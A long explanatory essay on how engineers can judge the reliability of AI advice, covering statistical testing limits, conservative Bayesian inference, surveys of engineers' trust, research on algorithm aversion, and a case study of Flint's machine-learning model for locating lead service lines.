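Discarding the old record completely is too strict, since most updates leave some things much as they were. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of a record carries over when a self-driving vehicle moves to new operating conditions. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle rose from 80 percent to 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised it to about 89.9 percent, and further scenarios from the old conditions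 added almost nothing. The calculation relied partly on the new conditions being easier, with adverse scenarios 9 percent of the time instead of 14 percent. Someone who updates a model usually has no comparable reason to expect an improvement on rare failures.

An owner can preserve a model's track record by keeping one version for years, although the model will become less accurate as the assets and their surroundings change. The owner can instead run each new version on old cases with known outcomes. This restores much of the record, as long as the developer did not train the new version on those cases.

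### Starting from other evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify all those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only one or two probabilities that she can defend, rather than a complete set of beliefs. The calculation then uses the complete set of beliefs least favourable to the system among all those consistent with her probabilities.

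Suppose the owner requires a mistake rate of at most 1 in 1,000. From earlier evidence, the assessor has a confidence of θ that the model achieves 1 in 10,000 or better. The least favourable reading is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if she is right and only just above 1 in 1,000 if she is wrong. After n independent cases without a mistake, her confidence that the model meets the requirement is at least

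θ × 0.9999ⁿ / (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Confidence before testing | Clean cases needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |

The 3/n rule requires about 3,000 cases. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs little more than a quarter as many, while one who starts with 50 percent needs about the same number as the rule requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues on similar grounds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

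Sceptics will question the basis for the 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous products had all succeeded. After n successes, an observer with no other information should give the next product a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 percent after ten. But applying that figure here would require knowing that each of the ten had a mistake rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which is just as hard to show. Salako and Muhammad, who work on the method, acknowledge that partial beliefs like this one strongly influence the result.

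Caution can also greatly increase the number of tests required. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many tests an assessor needs to be 99 percent sure that software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough, or 9,229 in total if one test fails. Under one conservative version of the same beliefs, the assessor needs 46,861 tests without a failure, or 52,320 in total if one fails.

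Test results are also harder to interpret when they may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects that test results may be correlated. The assessor begins 75 percent confident that software fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence at first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes can be a sign that the tests were too easy or that the testers were not detecting failures.

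Confidence does not fall in this way if the software might contain no faults, as a simple nuclear shutdown system might, but it can still level off below what a regulator wants. An assessor who starts 70 percent confident that there are no faults, and 10 percent confident that the tests are positively correlated, can never become more than about 87.5 percent confident by this method. Salako and Zhao do not expect software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults, so even this limited reassurance would rarely apply to AI advice.

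### Limiting the harm from bad advice

A better response is to design systems that do not need an extremely reliable adviser. *Design for Validation* states that the reliability of an aircraft computer system should not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately. Littlewood and Strigini gave an example from the UK nuclear industry, where guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

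A bridge owner could fit sensors that close the road if the structure moves unexpectedly. Suppose the model wrongly clears one in every 1,000 bridges that are about to collapse, and the sensors miss one collapse in 100. If the model and the sensors fail independently, both will miss one collapse in 100,000. But a brittle crack inside the steel may be invisible in photographs and also cause no movement until the bridge breaks. If the sensors miss one in five of the collapses that the model misses, both will miss one collapse in 5,000.

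The calculation depends on how often the sensors fail in the cases the model gets wrong, and there are very few such cases to study. Butler and Finelli made this objection to running several programs at once and taking a majority vote. They cited an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using differently built versions improves reliability somewhat. But an owner can't multiply the failure rates of two models trained on the same inspection records to estimate how often both will fail.

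An owner can avoid most of these calculations by letting the advice add precautions without removing any. The advice can prompt an extra inspection or an earlier repair, but it cannot cancel a scheduled inspection or reopen a closed bridge. If the model wrongly rates a bridge as safe, the usual inspection still takes place. The main risk is that inspectors look less carefully at a bridge the model has cleared. The owner also gives up the savings from inspecting less often, which may have been its reason for buying the model.

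Introducing the advice in stages also limits the harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a few vehicles operate at first and the developer adds more as the record grows. An infrastructure owner could start by using the advice on small bridges that have an easy detour. However, success on small bridges is weak evidence that the advice will work for long suspension bridges, and an owner with only two of those can't phase it in gradually.

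### Most advice is about smaller risks

The sceptics' argument does not apply to most of the advice engineers receive. If a utility digs at 400 addresses chosen at random and finds its model was right about 320, the model's accuracy there is probably between 76 and 84 percent. That is precise enough to plan a season's work. The utility can tolerate needless digs, and it can keep checking the model as crews expose more pipes. The same is true of draft reports, early cost estimates and the order of routine maintenance, where mistakes are common enough to measure and their consequences are tolerable.

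Sceptics can accept this and still warn that small mistakes add up when they share a cause. If a language model misquotes one clause of a building code and a firm copies the clause into its standard calculation, all 500 beams the firm designs with that calculation could be too weak.

### Engineers have no such proof either

No engineer could pass the test that sceptics set for AI. If an engineer has designed 200 bridges and none has fallen, the 3/n rule shows only that her designs fail less than about 1.5 percent of the time, and most of her bridges are too new to provide much evidence. Owners still rely on her, so it seems unfair to reject a model for lacking a proof that nobody demands from people.

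Littlewood and Strigini answered that conventional engineering has other grounds for confidence. Engineers use thoroughly tested design methods and a theory that explains why those methods work. They change successful designs gradually and make structures stronger than the expected load requires. Extra strength helps because physical structures usually respond smoothly to changes in load, so a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 19. Software often lacks this property, so a program that handles one input correctly may fail on an almost identical one.

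This is a good reason to trust an engineer's beam more than a model's unexplained answer, but an engineer can apply some of the same protections to AI advice. If a model proposes a beam, she can analyse it with established theory and add the usual safety margin. The margin covers modest errors in the load, but not a load calculation that leaves out the replacement boiler. She has no equivalent protection for a model's estimate that a corroded bridge has a 0.05 percent chance of collapse, because no established theory lets her check the figure.

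Sceptics can also point out that different engineers make different mistakes. One engineer's misunderstanding affects a few structures, but if 100 offices use the same model, they may all repeat its mistake. This is a difference of degree, since engineers share textbooks and codes, and separate people wrote the 27 program versions that failed together.

Littlewood and Strigini noted that conventional reliability calculations leave out design faults, which seem to cause many accidents, and they did not claim that existing practice is safe by comparison. They also accepted that a moderately reliable robot surgeon could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same operation. Bridge inspection may be similar. Inspectors in the FHWA study missed nearly all the small weld cracks, so a test on a few hundred cracks could show that a model finds more.

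Showing that a model can replace a safeguard that almost never fails is much harder than showing that it can add to one. Suppose existing inspections and repairs let only one bridge in a million collapse each year. An owner could add a model's warnings to them after a modest test, but to show by results alone that the model could safely replace them, the owner would again need 3 million cases.

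## What makes engineers trust or distrust AI advice

Engineers rarely know how often an AI tool fails, so their trust depends largely on things like how convincing its answers sound, what their colleagues think of it, and how much trouble they would be in if it were wrong. All of these can change an engineer's trust even when the tool's reliability stays the same.

### What engineers say in surveys

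Few US engineers say they trust AI completely. Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the 402 engineers and engineering students surveyed used AI in their work or studies. Six percent trusted the results without hesitation, 89 percent only after checking, and 5 percent not at all. According to R&D World (2026), these trust figures cover only the people who used AI, so the 6 percent is about 20 people.

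The survey is weak evidence about the profession. Omni Calculator calls its respondents a "targeted sample" without explaining how it found them, and it combines the answers of students and working engineers. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. It runs a website of online calculators, and its report ends by recommending more than 20 of them to engineers on the grounds that AI often struggles with precise mathematics.

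Larger surveys have concentrated on adoption. In *Artificial intelligence in construction report*, Sawhney and Pitman (2025) analysed the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) survey that Samsami cites, which asked more than 2,200 built-environment professionals about AI use, readiness, expected benefits, investment and barriers. Of the responses, 48 percent came from the UK. The most common barriers were a lack of skilled staff (46 percent), difficulty connecting AI to existing systems (37 percent) and poor data (30 percent). Respondents mentioned distrust only under "other", so the survey can't show how common it was.

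RICS's next survey received 3,148 responses from construction and commercial property. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of construction respondents used AI in some part of their work, whereas just over half had done so a year earlier. Trust may not have risen with use. Storey and colleagues attribute the increase in use partly to software companies adding AI features to firms' existing subscriptions, which gave firms AI tools without their separately deciding to buy them.

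The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) gives more insight into the reasons for trust, although it can't show how common any view is. The institute, which belongs to the trade association for US engineering firms, interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, public owners, technology suppliers, AI consultancies, licensing bodies, and the legal and insurance professions. One public owner did not mind whether engineers used AI, saying "I care whether the answer is right." Organisations with experienced engineers, good data and strict checking procedures were more confident about adopting AI than those that relied mainly on the technology. They were partly confident in their own ability to catch mistakes, so their confidence could be high even if they expected the AI to make many. The institute did not test whether their procedures worked.

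Senior managers may be gaining confidence fastest. ICE's *AI will transform the industry* (May 2026) reports on a discussion between the UK's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) and Bentley Systems, which sells engineering software. A Bentley vice president described "remarkable" growth in confidence over the previous six months, especially among senior leaders. This was a supplier's impression, and he may have met mostly managers already interested in buying.

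### Distrust does not show careful checking

Engineers who say they distrust AI may still check its answers poorly. In the Omni Calculator survey, 52 percent checked technical results with a quick hand calculation, and 29 percent consulted textbooks or manuals. A quick calculation can show that a beam is ten times too weak, but it will not show that the AI left out a load. These figures are also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

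Many software developers admit that they don't check AI output even though they don't fully trust it. The figures in the title of Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don't Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* come from a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and so benefits from publicising this gap. Developers can also often test their code by running it, which a bridge designer can't do with a bridge.

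Lack of time is one reason engineers skip checks on AI output. Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes collected interviews, survey answers and work journals from 17 US civil engineers with up to ten years' experience for *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*. One engineer preferred to work without AI because reviewing its output took as long as doing the task.

Whether AI saves an engineer time depends on how long its answers take to check and how often they are wrong. Suppose a task takes her T minutes without AI, checking the AI's answer takes c minutes, and the check finds every error. If the AI is wrong with probability q, and she does the task herself whenever it is, using AI takes c + qT minutes on average. This saves time only if c is less than (1 − q)T. For example, if the AI gets an hour-long calculation wrong 20 percent of the time, the check must take less than 48 minutes.

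If checking the AI's advice takes an hour, an engineer can either stop using the AI or check less thoroughly. In the Omni Calculator survey, 71 percent of respondents said AI saved time and only 9 percent said it improved accuracy. People who use a tool mainly to save time have a reason to shorten the check, especially close to a deadline.

Engineers can also avoid AI for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. Volpe and colleagues heard about some employers that blocked ChatGPT, apparently to protect clients' information. Another discouraged AI because its staff tended to accept answers without double-checking them, so its managers distrusted the users as well as the tool. The 17 engineers in the study can't represent the profession, and the researchers chose them partly because they were already taking part in related research.

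### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Air traffic controllers trust their software more in some situations than in others, which a survey question can't fully capture. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and in training, and held discussions with 12 of them. The controllers use software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. One said at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed when an aircraft was due to climb were not real. Another considered a tool right 90 percent of the time, but was cautious in situations where it had misled the controller before.

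Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is more and less reliable its "trust contours". Controllers keep revising it as they work and share what they learn with colleagues on their shift. An engineer might similarly learn that a pipe model works well on streets built in the 1950s but badly where owners have extended their houses. She couldn't give a good yes or no answer about whether she trusts the model, because it would depend on the street.

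However, Procter and Rouncefield did not measure whether the alerts that controllers ignored were false. Groups on different shifts used the same equipment differently, and some may have used it better than others. The study was part of a project to develop AI agents for air traffic control, but it covered only the controllers' existing tools.

Controllers can learn a tool's weaknesses because they see many alerts and soon find out how each situation develops. A crew digging up pipes can learn them too, but an engineer who receives two bridge warnings a year can't.

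### Blame for departing from routine

People may reject useful advice because they would be blamed if it failed. By the mid-1990s, scientists could forecast some seasonal changes in rainfall and temperature. They expected US water managers to use the forecasts eagerly, but few did. For *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps*, Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005) conducted more than 120 interviews in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area to find out why.

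Managers usually said the forecasts were unreliable, but only one person interviewed knew their accuracy firsthand, from evaluating them at work. Several others demanded at least 90 percent confidence but could give little reason for that figure or explanation of what it meant.

The forecasts had a slightly better than 50 percent chance of correctly predicting whether conditions across several states would be above, at or below average. If those three outcomes are equally likely, a random guess would be right a third of the time. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but not very useful to a manager who needed to know about rain in a single valley.

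Rayner and colleagues inferred from the interviews how managers expected others to react to their decisions:

| | Usual procedure | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Little attention: "business as usual" | Little attention: "why bother?" |
| **Bad outcome** | Some attention: "soon forgotten" | Much attention: "heads will roll" |

A manager gains almost nothing when a new method works, because nobody notices a reliable water supply. Suppose, for example, that a failure brings five times as much blame after a new method as after the usual one. A manager who wants as little blame as possible will adopt the new method only if it prevents more than 80 percent of the failures that would happen under the usual one. If the usual method fails in 10 percent of years and the new one would fail in 4 percent, switching would make the public much better off but double the manager's expected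 blame.

Fear of blame can also make people act on advice they consider unreliable. Emergency managers told Rayner and colleagues that they would need proof of a forecast's accuracy before sandbagging buildings, but during the El Niño of 1997 they sandbagged them anyway in response to public concern. If they had ignored a well-known warning and a flood had followed, they would have been blamed for the damage.

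A construction manager in California preferred less accurate forecasts because he had to install disruptive erosion protection whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held him responsible for damage from storms they missed. A bridge owner could likewise dislike a crack-detection model because every warning leaves a record that the owner knew of a possible problem.

Besides blame, managers cited water law, supply contracts, and dams and pipes that left little room to respond to a forecast. The interviews were not a random sample, but a survey of managers in South Carolina and part of Pennsylvania supports the conclusion that perceived reliability was not the most important factor. In *Feeling at risk matters* (2005), managers who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who considered them unreliable. The strongest predictor of use was whether managers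 expected weather problems in the next decade, and that expectation depended closely on whether they had experienced such problems in the past five years.

Official approval can reduce the risk of blame. People told Rayner and colleagues that once the US Army Corps of Engineers had tested and certified a technique, others could adopt it and defend their choice to regulators. Users often trusted whoever had approved the technique instead of examining it themselves. Getting a new technique into the Corps's own practice took 10 to 15 years. The supplier of an AI tool might replace its model many times in that period.

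People can come to depend on advice without understanding it. *Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) revisits organisations in the Pacific Northwest more than 15 years after the original interviews. Forecasts for the next three to five days had become important in water decisions, although most users had little idea how forecasters produced them. Seasonal forecasts still served mostly as background to planning.

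AI advice could also go from novelty to routine. The ACEC Research Institute suggests that, as AI becomes more widely used, firms may have to explain why they did not use an AI-assisted review. Using the tool would then be the safest choice for an engineer's career, even if the tool had not become more reliable.

### Before and after the first mistake

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms that make better predictions than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's.

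People who had seen a model perform had less confidence in it than people who had not, and were less likely to choose it over a person, even when they had seen it do better than that person. They also lost confidence faster in a model than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found an apparently opposite result in six experiments. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Logg and colleagues measured this by the weight people gave to the advice:

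(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an engineer first estimates that a culvert will cost 10 million, receives advice of 14 million and settles on 11 million, the weight is 25 percent. A weight of 0 percent would mean she ignored the advice, and 100 percent would mean she adopted it completely.

Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst's first experiment, most people who had not watched the model perform also chose it over the human.

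Later experiments support this explanation. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017), Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but differed in how much they relied on familiar ones that had made mistakes. When people saw that an adviser could learn, this offset the effect of familiarity.

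Losing trust in an AI tool after a mistake can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a new tool is either right 95 percent of the time or right 70 percent of the time, and considers both equally likely. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is the more accurate kind falls from 50 percent to 14 percent, because the less accurate kind makes six times as many mistakes. If the first mistake comes after 20 correct answers, that chance is still almost 99 percent. She should therefore take an early mistake seriously, but should not abandon a tool with a good record because of a single error.

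An engineer may also have reason to react more strongly to a mistake by software than to one by a colleague. A colleague who forgets to include a load may remember it next time, but a model that isn't updated will probably repeat the error on similar jobs. If she knows what went wrong, she can stop using the model for those jobs and keep it for others, as the air traffic controllers do with their tools.

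### How confident people are in themselves

Reliance on AI also depends on how good people think they are at the task. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experienced engineers could make the same mistake.

In *Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves* (2022), Leah Chong, Jonathan Cagan and colleagues studied people solving chess puzzles with AI suggestions. People decided whether to accept a suggestion based on their confidence in themselves rather than their confidence in the AI. They often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly, which lowered their self-confidence and led them to keep relying on it. In 2023, Chong, Cagan and colleagues extended the research to engineering design. They were concerned that designers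 who misjudged the AI's ability or their own would produce bad designs.

The chess puzzle result may not transfer to a design office, because a puzzle has a definite answer and a mistake does little harm. But it does suggest a danger for junior engineers, who may assume they have misunderstood when an AI tool gives them a strange answer. One respondent to RICS's 2026 survey worried that newly qualified staff were "blindly trusting" AI, although a single comment doesn't show how common this is.

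Engineers may therefore need to know how accurate their own judgments are, as well as how accurate the tool is. The engineer judging service lines, for example, could learn only from digging that she was wrong more often than right when she overrode the model.

### Explanations, stated confidence and control

Developers often add explanations to AI advice to increase trust. More trust helps only if people accept more correct advice without also accepting too much wrong advice.

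Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, engineers accept 60 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80 percent and 50 percent. The gap is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the explanations have made engineers more trusting without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They now accept 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the harm from accepting a wrong one is less than four times the benefit of accepting a right one.

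Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which tested people on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. AI advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations to the advice did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in a language model's answers without making the answers more accurate. Engineers therefore have reason to be wary of trusting advice about a beam more because it comes with a full page of reasoning.

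An explanation is more useful if it contains something an engineer can check. If the AI lists the loads it considered, an engineer who knows the building can notice that the replacement boiler is missing from the list. A general account of how carefully the AI balanced strength and cost would not help her find the omission.

Showing how confident an AI is can help people decide when to trust it, provided its stated probabilities are calibrated. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict incomes with AI advice. Seeing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people rely on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their final decisions were not more accurate. The researchers suggested that to correct the AI's mistakes, people also need knowledge it lacks.

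In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately. This wording reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. If a tool added the same warning to every answer, the warning would not help engineers decide which answers to check.

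Letting people adjust advice can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave people a choice between making their own forecasts and using an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot. This could matter to businesses. The paper cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used forecasting algorithms made fewer errors, although better-run firms may have been more likely to use them.

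Limiting people to small adjustments of a model's output suits cost estimates better than safety ratings. A planner who can change an estimate by up to 5 percent may accept one she would otherwise ignore, and her change can't make it much worse. The same limit would be dangerous for a bridge's safety rating, because an engineer who learns that a truck hit the bridge yesterday may need to reject the rating altogether. An owner could let engineers make small changes freely but ask for a written reason for large ones.

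## How Flint used, dropped and restored a model for finding lead pipes

Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning model to look for lead pipes in 2016 and 2017, stopped using it in 2018, and resumed in 2019 under a legal settlement. Crews dug up thousands of pipes in each period, so the city has an unusually good record of results with and without AI advice. Doubts about the model's accuracy played only a small part in the decision to drop it.

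### Bad records and expensive holes

In April 2014, while state-appointed managers controlled Flint's government, the city began taking water from the Flint River to save money. Officials did not treat the water properly, so it corroded the service lines and released lead into people's homes. The city returned to its previous source after 18 months. In 2016 it launched a programme called FAST Start to replace service lines made of lead or galvanized steel, both of which it considered hazardous.

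Nobody knew where Flint's lead pipes were. Officials found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps in the water department's basement. Abernethy and colleagues, the university researchers who built the model, compared the city's records with later inspections of the pipes. Of the 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanized steel in at least part of the line. Of the 84 listed simply as lead, 24 were copper throughout.

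Excavating a line cost about $5,000 if crews replaced it and $2,500 if they found copper and filled in the hole. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, could expose a pipe for about $250, but it couldn't dig through pavement, and 20 to 25 percent of attempts failed.

### Estimating the chance of lead at each home

The researchers started with the city's data on each of its 55,893 parcels of land, such as the age, value and location of the house. They added old pipe records, home water tests, and more than 3,000 inspections of the private part of the line, which inspectors can see in the basement without digging.

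The model worked in two stages. The first estimated the probability that each part of each line was hazardous. It used XGBoost, a program that fits many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts homes by questions such as whether the house is older than a certain age, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

The second stage adjusted for features that nearby homes shared but the data didn't include. In a voting precinct where crews had dug up many pipes, the adjustment depended mostly on what they had found there. In a precinct with few digs, it stayed close to the city average, so a few unusual results could not make a whole neighbourhood look dangerous.

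By September 2017, the city knew what the lines at 6,506 homes were made of. The researchers held back 1,606 of these homes and fitted the model to the rest. It classified 91.6 percent of the held-back homes correctly, whereas calling every home hazardous would have been correct for about 77 percent. The paper gives contradictory error rates, but its other figures are consistent only if the model identified 97 percent of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the safe ones.

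This test was fairly easy because contractors worked on groups of neighbouring homes, so a random split puts neighbours in both the training and test sets. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, describe a stricter method that keeps each neighbourhood entirely in one set, but they give no accuracy figure for it.

### Digging in order to learn

The first homes excavated were not representative of the city, because officials had chosen homes that seemed likely to have lead or housed people at particular risk, such as young children. In the autumn of 2016, crews found lead in the public part of the line in 165 of the first 171 excavations in this phase. A model fitted only to those homes would have predicted lead almost everywhere.

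The researchers therefore asked FAST Start to send hydrovac trucks to homes whose results would be more useful for training the model. They selected some to represent the city as a whole. They also proposed importance-weighted active learning, a method that picks homes at random but favours those whose pipe material is uncertain. If a home has a 99 percent chance of lead, digging there will probably only confirm the prediction, so the method concentrates on homes with a chance of around 70 percent. The researchers would then refit the model with the new results, and replacement crews would go to the homes with the highest probabilities of lead.

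A hydrovac check could also save money directly. It costs $250 and avoids a $2,500 excavation if the line is copper. If p is the probability that the line is hazardous, and ignoring failed attempts, the check is worthwhile when 2,500 × (1 − p) exceeds 250, or when p is below 90 percent. Above that, crews should go straight to replacing the line.

In a simulation on the homes already checked, the full method cut the share of wasted replacement visits from 18.8 to 2 percent and the cost of each replacement by 10.7 percent. FAST Start never followed the method as closely as the simulation did. Officials gave the researchers wide discretion over hydrovac inspections, but the model had less influence on which homes got new pipes because those decisions were more political.

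### What crews found in 2017 and 2018

The engineering firm AECOM took over the programme at the start of 2018 under a $5 million contract and did not use the model's predictions. The first three rows below come from Alexis Madrigal's article *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, in Route Fifty.

| | Through 2017, with the model | 2018 to mid-December, without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Homes dug** | 8,833 | 10,531 |
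| **Hazardous lines found** | 6,228 | 1,567 |
| **Success rate** | 70% | 15% |
| **Digs per hazardous line** | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| **Cost per line replaced** | $6,300 | $22,200 |

The last row uses a formula from Webb and colleagues, who put the cost of a dig that finds copper at $3,000. If r is the success rate, each replacement costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars.

Other accounts, including Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019), give success rates of 80 percent for 2017 and 21 percent for 2018. The 80 percent seems to count only visits where crews intended to replace a line. Abernethy and colleagues put that rate at 81.2 percent up to September 2017. By then, crews had replaced lines at 68 percent of all the homes checked, including homes the researchers had chosen to gather data.

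The 21 percent figure comes from an analysis submitted to a court in 2018. It probably covers only part of the year, since NRDC's *Flint case documents* lists a declaration by Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, on 1 October. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because Webb and colleagues report less than 20 percent for every month of 2018.

### Why the city dropped the model

One cause was a bad handover. FAST Start's first manager left in October 2017, but AECOM did not sign its contract until 28 December, so the two teams never worked together. Schwartz sent AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong said his firm had only a heat map of the city, but Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address.

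In August 2018, Bridge Michigan reported a sworn statement in which Wong said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict what buried pipes were made of, and that developing a sound model could cost up to $350,000. An appendix to the statement included a map based on the researchers' predictions, which they had given the city for free.

The mayor, Karen Weaver, had other reasons. According to Wong, her administration did not want to explain to a council member why no work was happening in their district. AECOM therefore created ten zones across the city and initially gave contractors 600 addresses in each. Weaver also said that residents complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." She told crews to check every house in the areas where they worked. The model was bound to cause such complaints because it ranked individual homes and could give two houses on the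 same street very different probabilities.

In mid-2018, crews found lead in some lines that had appeared to be copper because the small hydrovac holes had exposed too little of the pipe. Weaver replaced hydrovac inspections with full excavation, which she said gave residents a "100 percent guarantee". The discovery also cast some doubt on the model, since it had been trained partly on hydrovac results.

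Flint's residents had good reason to want proof. Officials had dismissed their complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling water, and state regulators had tried to discredit whistleblowers. Wong said that if crews skipped a home, the city would have to tell the people living there to trust a computer model, and he was sure they would not. But he was a contractor speaking for residents, and not all of them agreed. At a council meeting about extending AECOM's contract, one of them, Arthur Woodson, complained that the firm should have been using the model.

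Wanting certainty at every home is reasonable, and a more accurate model would not fully provide it. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 homes a 2 percent chance of having a lead pipe. The city has good reason to dig elsewhere first, but about 20 of those homes have lead pipes. Until its pipe is excavated, each family has to decide whether to keep using a water filter without knowing if its home is one of them.

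By that standard, 2018 was a success, because crews checked more homes that year than in all the programme's earlier years combined. Allen Overton, a pastor whose group was suing the city, replied that what mattered was how many lead pipes crews removed.

### The return to the model

Overton's group had sued the city and state in 2016 along with the environmental organisation NRDC, the ACLU of Michigan and a Flint resident. According to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a settlement in March 2017 required the state to provide $97 million to replace the lines. The plaintiffs argued that the city's digging in 2018 violated the settlement, and the state said it would suspend payments because the city had stopped prioritising homes likely to have hazardous lines.

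In February 2019, the parties agreed to bring the model back. It produced a list of about 4,000 homes, which the city had to finish before digging anywhere else. The researchers soon reported that the success rate had risen from 15 to 70 percent, according to BlueConduit's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*.

Official counts over a longer period show a lower success rate. Michigan DEQ's *DEQ Actions Summary* (2019) lists 20,490 homes dug and 7,966 lines replaced by late January 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) gives totals of 26,106 homes and 9,736 lines by October 2020. Between those dates, crews found 1,770 hazardous lines in 5,616 digs, a success rate of 32 percent, or 3.2 digs per line. The rate should fall as crews work down a ranked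 list. These figures also include digs made before the new agreement took effect and digs at homes that were not on the list.

The 2018 results were a misleading guide to how many lines remained. In January 2019, the city estimated from its previous efforts that it had 1,654 lines left to replace. Crews had replaced more than that by October 2020, and they later replaced over 1,000 others.

Missed deadlines and trouble getting owners' permission delayed the rest of the work. A federal court found the city in contempt in March 2024, and the state then took over. Crews finished the homes covered by the settlement in mid-2025, then replaced about 500 more lines. They removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), a statement from the state's environment department (EGLE). Michigan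 Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the final count as 31,930 addresses excavated, with 11,600 hazardous lines replaced, 1,380 cut and capped, and 18,950 found to be copper.

### How much difference the model made

Dropping the model explains only part of the fall from 70 to 15 percent, because by 2018 fewer hazardous lines were left to find. Crews eventually checked about 28,000 homes under the settlement and replaced nearly 11,000 lines, or 39 percent. Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 19,200 homes, of which about 4,800, or 25 percent, had hazardous lines. No method could have found hazardous lines in 70 percent of the 10,531 digs in 2018, since that would have required about 7,400 such lines.

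Through 2017, crews found hazardous lines 1.8 times as often as they would have by choosing homes at random. In 2018, they found them only 0.6 times as often as random choice would have, because they concentrated on neighbourhoods with little lead. The easiest finds may well have come first, but that doesn't explain why crews then did worse than chance.

The best evidence for the model comes from 2018, when AECOM chose where to dig without using it. Webb and colleagues compared the model's predictions from pre-2018 data with what crews found in the five precincts with the most digging.

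| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
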